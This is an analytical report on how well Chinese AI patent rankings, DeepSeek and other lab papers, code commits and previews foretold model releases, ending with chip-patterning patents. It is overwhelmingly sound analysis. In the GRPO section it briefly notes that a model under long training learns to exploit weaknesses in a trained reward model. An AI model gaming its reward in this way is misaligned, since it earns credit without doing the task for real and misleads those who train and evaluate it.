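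IBM and Microsoft own the most AI patents in the United States. The top four owners in China are Tencent, Baidu, the telecoms company Huawei and State Grid, the state electricity company. Five universities follow, and Alibaba is tenth. Alibaba is not in the top ten for machine learning, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and ByteDance are not in the top ten for any field.

Fang and colleagues also tested the common criticism that Chinese companies file worthless patents to collect subsidies. They measured how a company's share price changed around the day it received a patent, and found that investors in both countries valued AI patents more than other patents. This makes it unlikely that listed companies' AI patents are mostly worthless. But the method multiplies a company's return by its market value, so AI patents would also look more valuable if larger companies owned more of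 them. It also leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which had no listed shares in the years studied.

*China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, extends this finding to patents held by universities. Because universities have no share price, Fang and colleagues relied on citations for these patents. They report that Chinese private companies were more likely to cite state companies and research institutions (a combined score of 0.533) than other private companies (0.467).

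This comparison is misleading because it adds two groups together and compares their total with a single group. The scores are already adjusted for the number of patents each group owns and add up to 1, so a company with no preference would give each of the three groups 0.333. Private companies favoured other private companies (0.467), cited state companies about as often as expected (0.321) and cited research institutions much less often (0.212). Private companies evidently find some use for state-sector patents but don't prefer them.

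Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI patents relied more on American technology than other Chinese patents did, while American AI patents relied less on Chinese technology than other American patents did. The imbalance was greatest in algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. Stanford HAI seems to contradict this, since it reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less.

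Both can be true, because Fang and colleagues measure reliance relative to domestic technology:

reliance = (foreign citations / foreign patents) / (domestic citations / domestic patents)

In an invented example, there are 4 million Chinese patents and 2 million American ones. Chinese patents cite American ones 10,000 times and each other 40,000 times, which gives a reliance of 0.5 after adjusting for the number of patents in each country. American patents, whose applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, cite Chinese ones 30,000 times and each other 300,000 times. They make three times as many cross-border citations, but their reliance is only 0.05. Reliance is probably more useful to a forecaster than the raw count, and it suggests that Chinese AI patents often follow American work.

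### A ranking test

WIPO's 2024 landscape report credited inventors in China with 38,210 generative AI inventions and inventors in the United States with 6,276. These totals cover 2014 to 2023, according to UN News' *China-based inventors lead on global GenAI patents* (2024). China has since sped up, publishing over 43,000 more patent families in 2024 and 2025.

WIPO published the landscape in July 2024, six months before R1, so its ranking of patent owners can be tested against what followed. PYMNTS's *China's AI Patent Boom* lists the top ten, six of which are Chinese. The table shows how many notable models Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's list, attributes to each organisation in 2025.

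| | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2023 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2,074 | Not on the chart |
| Ping An (insurance) | 1,564 | Not on the chart |
| Baidu | 1,234 | 1 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 607 | Not on the chart |
| Alibaba | In the top ten, below 607 | 11 |
| ByteDance | In the top ten, below 607 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Outside the top ten | 4 |
| Tsinghua University | Outside the top ten | 4 |
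| Moonshot AI | Outside the top ten | 3 |
| Zhipu AI | Outside the top ten | 3 |
| MiniMax | Outside the top ten | 2 |

An analyst who expected each of the six Chinese patent owners to produce at least two notable models would have been right only about Alibaba and ByteDance, a precision of 33%. Seven Chinese organisations in the table produced at least two, so recall was 29%. The six owners' ranking by patents was almost the reverse of their ranking by notable models, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). Six cases are too few to show that patents are a negative signal, but they don't support the idea that more patents mean better models.

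Patent rankings were also a poor guide to model performance in 2026. ByteDance, which had the best Chinese model on Arena in March, was near the bottom of the patent top ten, and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, did not make the list.

Patent counts also fail to identify the leading model developers in the United States, so subsidies can't be the main reason they fail. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, more than anyone else, but only 35 patent filings worldwide by the end of the year, according to WIPO. IBM had 821 patent families and isn't on the chart of model developers. Google did well on both measures, with 1,083 families and 12 models. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, and notes that OpenAI's patents cover product features such as code generation and text editing, not the design of its underlying models.

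One company can also account for most of a national total. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, became the world's largest owner of generative AI patents with 2,985 families. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025. Japan's yearly total rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, enough to overtake South Korea. Without SoftBank, the 2025 total would have been roughly 850. SoftBank is not on the chart of notable models either.

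#### The four start-ups

Published rankings give no patent counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI or MiniMax, before or after their main releases. National Law Review's list of Chinese patent owners from WIPO's update includes internet platforms, power companies, an insurer and universities, but none of these four companies. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, made the top 25 with 353 patent families, so each of the four probably has fewer. Getting exact counts requires searching the patent office's database under legal names, which can differ from brand names. MiniMax's main company in Shanghai, for example, is called Xiyu Technology.

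Even a complete patent search would have found little in time to anticipate DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. If the company had filed an application on its first day, the patent office would by default have published it in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. An application from Moonshot AI's first months, also in 2023, would have become public in the second half of 2024, less than a year before Kimi K2. Rankings that add up a decade of patents also favour older companies, but several of the best Chinese models come from young ones.

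#### Technique and timing

Patent counts were no better at showing which technique mattered. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, 2,370 patent families were published on generative adversarial networks, an older technique, and 881 on large language models. By 2025 large language models led, with over 14,100 families to 5,245. WIPO attributes the surge in language-model patents largely to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and to the delay before applications become public, so in this case the patents lagged the product release.

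### Subsidies, targets and tax status

Chinese totals also rose because officials rewarded filing. The national plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents for every 10,000 people, and the next plan raised it to 12. Local governments competed to meet such targets, and some paid applicants more than an application cost. Companies seeking the lower tax rate for high-tech enterprises earned points for intellectual property, and could earn them quickly with utility models. In 2015 Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated that subsidy programmes had raised patent counts by more than 30%.

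China's patent office ordered an end to subsidies for applications by June 2021 and began to reject "abnormal" applications, such as those that contain made-up results or split one idea into many filings. Grants of utility models fell from about 3.1 million in 2021 to 2.1 million in 2023. The plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced the old target with one for "high-value" patents, which include inventions with foreign protection and patents that owners have kept for over ten years.

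A change in these rules can look like a change in research. If subsidies had raised applications by 30%, ending them would cut applications by 23%, even if laboratories' research did not change. Because applications take 18 months to become public, a drop that began in mid-2021 would have appeared around the end of 2022. American restrictions on chip sales began in October 2022, so an analyst could easily have blamed the drop on them. Rule changes can also raise the count. The patent office issued guidelines on AI applications in 2024 (National Law Review, 2025), and clearer rules could encourage companies to file more, or to describe more inventions as AI.

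General subsidies distort AI's share of patents less than the number of AI patents, because they raise AI and other patents alike. In the data from Fang and colleagues, AI's share of Chinese patent grants rose from 3% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023, which general subsidies can't easily explain. Rewards specifically for AI could have contributed, as could companies adding AI to ordinary inventions. But a real shift towards AI probably accounts for the largest part of the rise, since the share also rose in the United States, from 15% to 21%.

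### What corrections cost in time

Nestor Maslej, who edits the AI Index, told Fortune (2024) that approval rates vary with national laws and that patents give only part of the picture. Analysts usually try to correct for this by counting only the better patents, but each correction delays their results.

| Patents counted | What the analyst waits for | Approximate time after first filing |
|---|---|---|
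| All applications | Publication | 18 months |
| Grants only | Examination | 34 months |
| Inventions filed abroad | Publication in a second country | 18 months to 3 years |
| Patents with citations | A first citation | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| Renewed patents | The owner's decision to keep paying fees | 5 years or more |

Counting only grants excludes applications that fail examination. Examination in China took an average of 15.5 months in 2024, so a successful application that was published after the full 18 months and then examined would be granted about 34 months after filing. Companies that request early publication can get a patent sooner. Fang and colleagues counted only grants, and Tencent and Baidu still topped their list of Chinese owners, so excluding failed applications did not make the ranking a better guide to frontier models.

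As a shortcut, some analysts divide a country's patent grants by its applications in the same year. Tech Monitor gives 0.414 for China and 0.787 for the United States, and concludes that China's 70% share overstates its position by a factor of about two. But the ratio can't be a success rate, because Taiwan's is 1.098 and no office can grant more applications than it receives. The grants in a given year come from applications filed in earlier years, so growth in filings lowers the ratio. If 60% of applications succeed after two years and filings grow by 30% a year, the ratio is 0.36. Part of China's low ratio may therefore reflect fast growth in filings.

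Patent protection abroad costs more, so companies tend to seek it for inventions they value. WIPO found that only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. This share will rise as owners file in more countries, so figures for the most recent years are always too low. Counting only these international families also undercounts the inventions of companies that sell mainly in China, however good their technology is.

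Citations take longer still, since most AI patents receive their first one two to three years after publication. Renewals may be the most reliable sign of value, because owners must pay rising yearly fees to keep a patent, but renewals come long after the models built in the same period are obsolete. Foreign filings and renewals have also become less reliable in China since the government made them part of its definition of a high-value patent, which gives officials a reason to encourage both.

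All these corrections remove weak patents from the total, but they can't add inventions that a laboratory never patented. DeepSeek would still be missing from the ranking, even if Ping An might move down it.

### What patents show that papers leave out

Patents are more useful for studying how companies apply AI, which an analyst who counted only papers on new methods could miss. China Southern Power Grid has 622 generative AI patent families, and State Grid is now among the largest owners. Neither is likely to release a frontier model, but their patents suggest that Chinese power companies are trying to use generative AI in their own operations. Chinese patent grants in computer vision have also grown quickly since 2022, which Fang and colleagues think may reflect industrial use, investment or government support.

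Patents also describe engineering that researchers rarely write papers about. One Chinese patent among Stanford HAI's examples covers a system that learns from past traffic and from processor, memory and network use to predict how much capacity each service in a computing cluster needs. Such details can help an outsider work out how a company runs its computers, even years later. The server maker Inspur, with 486 generative AI patent families, may be worth following for the same reason.

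Each application also names its inventors. If several engineers who filed together at one company later appear on another's applications, an analyst can infer that a team has moved and look up its earlier work. The names are published too late to predict the new employer's next language model, but they may still help identify who is building its hardware.

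## Technical papers that came before Chinese model releases

DeepSeek hardly appears in patent rankings, but in the year before R1 it published papers on most of the methods that went into the model. These papers are stronger evidence than ASPI's national shares that outsiders could have foreseen R1, because they name the company and describe the technique. The strength of that evidence depends on what a reader could have concluded from each paper on the day it came out.

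### The papers behind R1

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, January 2024) described a new version of the mixture-of-experts design. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them on each token. The new version splits each expert into smaller ones and has the router choose more of them. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. A few additional experts process every token and hold common knowledge, so the others can specialise.

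"DeepSeekMoE" (January 2024) described a 16-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B with roughly 40% of the computation. It also gave early results for a 145-billion-parameter version, which matched DeepSeek's older 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation. A reader at the time could have inferred that DeepSeek had found a way to train large models with less computation and would soon use it. DeepSeek did so in May with the 236-billion-parameter V2. But the paper did not cover training models to reason, and matching Llama 2 was unremarkable ten months after GPT-4's release.

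#### GRPO

A month later, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained a small model for mathematics and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek later used for R1. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned high rewards. The usual method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

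Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's "advantage". For example, if the model gives 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn 1 and the rest 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all the same, and the model learns nothing from the question.

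GRPO therefore needs a model that is already fairly good. If a model is right in 1% of its attempts and all questions are equally hard, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. R1's starting model scored 15.6% on a mathematics competition, and at that rate about 93% of groups will contain one. When DeepSeek published the training method in February 2024, it did not yet have a strong enough model to use it on.

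The reported gain was also modest, with GRPO raising the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Shao and colleagues thought the gain probably didn't come from better fundamental ability, which gave readers a reason not to expect much more. When they let the model try each problem many times, they found that training had made correct answers more frequent but had not increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once.

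Shao and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens during training, while DeepSeek let R1's run to 32,768. Shao's team also used a trained model to assign rewards, and found that rewarding each step of the reasoning worked better than rewarding only the final answer. For R1's reasoning training, DeepSeek instead checked final answers with fixed rules, because a model under long training learns to exploit weaknesses in a trained reward model. Someone relying on the 2024 paper could have predicted R1's training algorithm, but would probably have got its rewards wrong.

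#### Latent attention

The report on V2, from May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention. A language model keeps a record of the tokens it has already processed, called the KV cache, which grows with the text and takes up scarce memory. Latent attention stores a compressed version of each token's entry:

c = Wh

The vector h is the model's internal representation of the token and contains thousands of numbers. The learned matrix W turns h into a much shorter vector c, from which the model later reconstructs the attention keys and values. DeepSeek reported a cache 93.3% smaller than that of its 67-billion-parameter model.

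DeepSeek published this method together with V2, the model that used it, so the paper could not have helped anyone predict V2, but it came out nearly eight months before V3. In hindsight, the method was also useful for R1, because long reasoning fills the cache and each step of R1's reinforcement learning needed 512 long answers. But in May 2024 OpenAI had not yet released a model that reasoned at length, so a reader would more likely have forecast cheaper chatbots, which did come first. DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies that same month.

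#### R1-Lite and V3

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online, claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised to release open models. It also published a chart in which the model's scores rose with longer reasoning. Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted that the release had no model card or detailed account of the training. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* added that DeepSeek had given no date for the open release.

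The preview was a much clearer signal than any of the papers. It identified the company and showed roughly how capable the model was, two months before the release. Alibaba previewed its own reasoning model, QwQ, eight days later. By the end of November, even someone who had read none of the papers could have safely predicted that some Chinese company would release a strong reasoning model within a few months.

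V3 followed on 26 December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. It combines the expert design from January with the latent attention from May. DeepSeek estimated that training cost $5.576 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 per hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also disclosed that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", so R1 already existed in some form, and DeepSeek now had a much stronger model to train it from. A reader could have used these facts to forecast most of what happened next, but only 25 days ahead.

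None of DeepSeek's earlier papers had shown that reinforcement learning alone could improve a model as much as it improved R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did use some examples to train R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

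The papers were therefore good evidence of which techniques would be used, some evidence of which labs would release capable models, and little evidence of when. Even as a guide to the labs they were incomplete, because Moonshot AI released a comparable reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, with far fewer papers leading up to it.

The training cost that alarmed investors a week after R1's release had already been public for a month, so the stock market shock is poor evidence that the information was unavailable.

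### Lead times for nine methods

R1 is one case. The table covers nine methods from three Chinese companies and shows the time between the first public version of each paper and the first major release that used the method or a close successor.

| Method | Paper | Release | Lead time | Same method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and shared experts | 11 Jan 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 6 May 2024 | 4 months | Yes |
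| GRPO | 5 Feb 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 6 May 2024 | 3 months | Yes |
| Latent attention | 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 6 May 2024 | None | Yes |
| Load balancing without an extra penalty | 28 Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 Dec 2024 | 4 months | Yes |
| Native Sparse Attention | 16 Feb 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 29 Sep 2025 | 7 months | No, a successor |
| Muon at large scale | 24 Feb 2025 | Kimi K2, 11 Jul 2025 | 4.5 months | Modified |
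| Gated attention | 10 May 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 11 Sep 2025 | 4 months | Yes |
| Hyper-connections with constraints (mHC) | 31 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 24 Apr 2026 | 4 months | Yes |
| Engram | 12 Jan 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sep 2026 | 8 months | Modified |

The median lead time between a paper and the model release that used its method is four months. The paper that introduced GRPO came out nearly a year before R1, the release that people most wanted to predict. In between, DeepSeek used GRPO on an ordinary chat model, with no comparable effect.

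Four months is probably typical because companies publish late. V3's main training run took less than two months, so a company could easily choose a method, and even begin training with it, before posting the paper. The paper can still be a leading indicator for outsiders, but it is unlikely to give them much more than four months' notice.

Whether a paper counts as a successful prediction depends on how closely its method must match the one in the released model. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Native Sparse Attention reduced that computation by combining compressed summaries of the text, selected blocks and the most recent tokens. V3.2-Exp instead used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small scoring component picks out individual tokens. A forecaster relying on the paper would have been right that DeepSeek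 would adopt some form of sparse attention, but wrong to expect the published version. V4 came closer to Native Sparse Attention. According to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang software for running models, V4's layers combine the last 128 tokens with text compressed at a ratio of either 4:1, from which the model selects entries, or 128:1.

Muon is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024. Moonshot AI showed in February 2025 that Muon also worked for large language models. Moonshot then used it to train Kimi K2, adding a step that stops the scores inside the attention mechanism from growing too large. Alibaba published a paper on gated attention, which lets a model turn down the output of an attention layer. It used the method unchanged in Qwen3-Next, a mid-sized model, but the larger Qwen3.5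 did not follow until February 2026, nine months after the paper.

#### Methods move between companies

DeepSeek also adopted Muon, in V4, 14 months after Moonshot AI's paper. A forecaster who treated that paper as a signal only about Moonshot AI would have been right about Kimi K2 but missed V4. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead, following work that Meta published in April 2024, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that V3 predicts the extra tokens one after another. mHC builds on hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers proposed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) traces part of its architecture to YOCO, a design that researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University published more than two years earlier, in May 2024.

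Published methods are therefore a weaker guide to who will build a model than the R1 case suggests. Someone who followed only papers by DeepSeek's staff would have missed Muon and YOCO, but a list wide enough to include both would also have included hundreds of methods DeepSeek never adopted.

### DeepSeek-V4 as a forward test

For V4, people made predictions before the release, which makes it a fairer test. On the last day of 2025, DeepSeek posted *mHC* (2025), on the connections between a model's layers. A normal model carries its internal state past each layer, and the layer only adds a correction. Hyper-connections widen this path into several parallel streams:

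Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗF(AₗXₗ)

X holds the streams and F is the layer. A and C control what enters and leaves the layer, and B mixes the streams. The model multiplies the streams by a new B at every layer. If each B enlarged the signal by 5%, the signal would be almost 19 times as large after 60 layers, and training could fail. mHC allows only non-negative numbers in B and makes each row and column add up to 1, so mixing averages the streams and can't amplify them.

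Twelve days later DeepSeek published Engram, a large table of stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. The model looks up familiar phrases in the table instead of recomputing them. In experiments on models with about 27 billion parameters, both papers reported gains on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test, of about seven points for mHC and five for Engram. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-authored both papers.

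Business Insider asked two analysts about mHC in early January. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia was sure that DeepSeek would use it in its next model. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research thought it could become the basis of V4 and doubted that DeepSeek would release a separate R2. Many online commentators expected V4 to use Engram as well. On 9 January, The Information, citing people with knowledge of the plans, reported that DeepSeek would release V4 in mid-February and that V4 had beaten Claude and GPT models at coding in DeepSeek's internal tests.

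| | Expected in January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| mHC | In the next model | Right |
| Engram | In V4 | Wrong, first used in V4.1-Flash |
| Date | Mid-February | 24 April, about nine weeks late |
| Coding | Better than Claude and GPT | Behind Claude Opus 4.5 on DeepSeek's own test |

The last row relies on the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4 passed 67% of 30 programming tasks from DeepSeek engineers' work, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between V4 and Opus 4.5 was about one task, so the prediction about Opus 4.5 was wrong by less than it seems. But Opus 4.5 was already five months old when V4 came out. DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the best models, and CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind overall.

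The two papers supported forecasts about technique, but the date and coding forecasts did not come from papers. One of the two technique forecasts was right, which is respectable for such a specific question, though two cases are very few.

Earlier papers had covered only part of V4. The report lists mHC, Muon and a new attention design as the main upgrades over V3. DeepSeek had published mHC four months earlier, and Moonshot AI's paper on Muon was 14 months old. The attention design used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, known since V3.2-Exp, but its method of compressing text, which accounts for much of V4's efficiency, was largely new. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a standard older design would use. Someone who had read every DeepSeek paper up to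 April would have known that V4 was likely to handle long texts more efficiently, but could not have predicted gains of this size.

#### Plans in technical reports

The final pages of the V4 report gave the best forecast of V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek planned to simplify the architecture, try "more sparse embedding modules" (citing Engram), make responses faster, add images, improve performance on long, multi-step tasks, and prepare better data. Five months later, V4.1-Flash had a simpler attention design, a modified version of Engram with 196 billion parameters, faster generation and image input. It was also trained on a large collection of automatically generated agent tasks.

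Some of these plans were so vague that they could hardly fail, since every company wants better data. But DeepSeek might well not have adopted Engram or added images, so those successes count for more. The V3 report had a similar list, which included extending the length and depth of the model's reasoning, 25 days before the release of R1. It also included looking for ways past the limits of the transformer, but V4 still uses that design.

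V4.1-Flash is also a good example of progress that papers on methods can't reveal. DeepSeek writes that the model's post-training, the stage after it has learned from general text, "introduces no algorithmic innovation", and attributes the gains at this stage to more data, more tasks and more practice. If most of the improvement in agents comes from data that companies keep private, analysts who track every new method could still be surprised by the models.

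### Methods that did not reach the next model

All nine methods in the lead-time table reached a product in some form. At about the same time, the same laboratories published other methods that did not appear in their next releases.

| Company and date | Release | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2024 | R1 | GRPO | Rewards for each reasoning step |
| Moonshot AI, February 2025 | Kimi K2 | Muon | MoBA, a form of sparse attention |
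| Alibaba, May 2025 | Qwen3-Next | Gated attention | ParScale, which runs several versions of an input in parallel |
| DeepSeek, December 2025 and January 2026 | V4 | mHC | Engram |

The table was built so that each row contains one success, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It seems that a reader could not have told in advance which method in each row would succeed, since both came from the same company and had good results. Moonshot AI had used MoBA for long requests in its Kimi chatbot before it published the paper, which looks like a strong sign of commitment, but Kimi K2 used latent attention, which DeepSeek had published a year earlier.

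DeepSeek also left other published work out of R1 and V4. In August 2024, it used tree search, which explores many possible next steps as a chess program does, to prove mathematical theorems. The R1 paper later listed tree search among the attempts that had failed. In October 2025, DeepSeek proposed storing text as images to save memory, but V4 instead saved memory by compressing attention. DeepSeek's Janus models, from 2024 and early 2025, could generate images. V4 handled only text, and V4.1-Flash accepts images but cannot produce them.

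#### The giant models of 2021

The worst false alarms came earlier, in 2021. Alibaba described versions of its M6 model with 100 billion parameters in March, one trillion in May and ten trillion in the autumn. In June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wudao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. An analyst who measured capability by parameter count would have concluded that China had caught up or moved ahead, but no Chinese company had anything comparable to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022.

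Both were mixture-of-experts models, so they used only a small part of their parameters on each token. Alibaba's own paper contained enough information to discount the headline. It trained the ten-trillion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia V100 chips in about ten days. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, so the whole run could have used no more than

512 × 864,000 seconds × 125 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²²

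operations. GPT-3 needed about 3.1 × 10²³. Alibaba's model had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but had received less than a fifth of the training computation, and in practice chips run well below their maximum speed. Outsiders could check much less about Wudao 2.0, because the academy published few details of how it trained the full model and how well it performed.

The alarm was partly right. Chinese laboratories were working on very large mixture-of-experts models three years before V2, and nearly all the leading Chinese models now use that design. The papers were a correct sign of the technique, but readers mistook them for evidence of a level of capability. The same mistake is still easy to make, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

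### Code changes and previews as signals of timing

Papers seldom indicate when a model will be released, but software changes sometimes do. Most people run open-weight models with shared programs such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM or SGLang. A model with a new architecture won't run in these programs until someone adds support for it, and companies want that support ready on the day of release. The code is public, so outsiders can see the changes.

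| Signal | Date | Release | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite preview | 20 Nov 2024 | R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 61 days |
| Qwen3 code submitted to Transformers | 21 Mar 2025 | Qwen3, 29 Apr 2025 | 39 days |
| Qwen3-Next code submitted to Transformers | 9 Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 11 Sep 2025 | 2 days |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | V3.2, 1 Dec 2025 | 63 days |
| "MODEL1" in DeepSeek's attention code | 20 Jan 2026 | V4, 24 Apr 2026 | 94 days |

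These signals usually come later than papers and closer to the release. Alibaba had little reason to submit code for Qwen3 unless it intended to release the model soon. The code also showed the model's name and some of its architecture, but not how well it would perform. The time between code and release varied from two days to three months, so an analyst who saw new code could forecast a release with some confidence, but not the week.

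The V4 signal was the most ambiguous. On the first anniversary of R1, developers noticed references to an unknown "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, the public code for DeepSeek's attention method. The references seemed to confirm reports of a February release, but V4 came out more than two months after that. Companies can also avoid leaving such traces by sharing designs privately. LMSYS described detailed optimisations for V4 the day after the release, so its engineers had probably seen the design beforehand under a confidentiality agreement.

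Previews are the easiest signals to interpret because the company announces them. DeepSeek described V3.2-Exp as an intermediate step towards its next architecture. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, Raschka recalls predicting in September 2025 that DeepSeek had released it to prepare other people's software for a later model. V3.2 arrived two months later with the same attention method. Raschka wrote this account after the prediction had come true, so readers may want to check the original before giving him full credit, but his reasoning was sound and others could apply it to the next experimental release.

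A preview can also make it unclear which event a forecast is about. DeepSeek (2026) called the April version of V4 a preview and released its open weights the same day, but the general release of V4-Pro followed in August. Measured to August, mHC's lead time would be more than seven months. The technical report reached arXiv in June, so an analyst who followed only arXiv would have read about V4 two months after anyone could download it.

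### How choosing cases afterwards inflates accuracy

Tracing a successful model backwards will always turn up early papers, because every model uses earlier methods and technical reports cite them. This approach measures something close to recall (the share of successful models that had early papers), which readers can easily mistake for precision (the share of early papers that led to successful models).

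Suppose Chinese laboratories publish 60 papers on new methods in a year, and 12 of those methods reach a major model. A forecaster who predicted that every method would reach a major model would be right 20% of the time, but a historian who started from the finished models and traced those 12 methods back would find an earlier paper for each one.

The lead-time table has the same fault. It includes only methods that reached a product, so its median of four months measures how long adoption takes when it happens, not how likely it is. Counting modified methods as successes makes the record look better still. Only six of the nine releases used the published method essentially unchanged, and one of those six came without advance notice.

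Predicting a common event can also inflate accuracy. DeepSeek released updated models in January, March, May, August, September and December 2025, so on any day between R1 and V3.2, its next release was less than three months away. A forecaster who predicted a new DeepSeek model within three months of every paper from that period would have been right every time, but would have been just as accurate without reading the papers. The papers add information only if they help predict something less common, such as a new architecture or a jump in capability like R1's.

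Outcomes can also change after the analyst has counted them. Engram counted as a failure in April 2026, when V4 came out without it, and as a success in September. ParScale or DeepSeek's method of storing text as images might still appear in a later model. The score therefore depends on the deadline. mHC passes a six-month deadline but Engram doesn't, and extending the deadline to twelve months lets both pass but makes the forecast much less precise about when to expect them.

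## Chip-making patents and the processors that followed

Patents should give more useful warning of new chips than of language models, because a factory needs years to install machines, run test wafers and learn to produce enough working chips to sell. This can be tested on a Chinese case from March 2024, when journalists read two patents as a sign that China could make 5-nanometre chips without the most advanced machines. In late 2025 Huawei released a phone with a new processor, and engineers took it apart.

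Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of calculations. A chip with more transistors in the same area can do more calculations, usually with less energy for each. Because of American export controls, Chinese laboratories rely partly on domestic AI accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs its chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is their main manufacturer.

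The processor in this test, the Kirin 9030, is a phone chip, so it is only indirect evidence about accelerators. Size is one reason. The Kirin covers about 1.4 square centimetres, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, while a large accelerator can cover about 8. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield, or share of chips that work, is

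yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.3, the yield is about 66% for the phone chip and 9% for the accelerator. Manufacturers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so the real difference is smaller. But accelerators also need very fast memory and fast links between chips, which a phone can do without.

### How quadruple patterning works

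Chipmakers shine light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a coated silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of these can print parallel lines whose centres are about 76 nm apart, a distance called the pitch.

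Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) turns each printed line into four. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC used it to make the Kirin's fins, the thin upright strips of silicon in its transistors, from lines 128 nm apart:

1. The factory prints temporary lines with a pitch of 128 nm.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches away the flat parts of the film. A narrow wall, called a spacer, remains on each side of every line.
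3. It removes the original lines. There are now two spacers for each, with a pitch of 64 nm.
4. It coats the spacers with a second film and etches that in the same way.
5. It removes the first spacers. The second set has a pitch of 32 nm and serves as the stencil for the fins.

The process is called "self-aligned" because the thickness of the films sets the position of the new lines. Printing the lines with separate exposures would require the machine to align each mask with the previous one to within a few nanometres.

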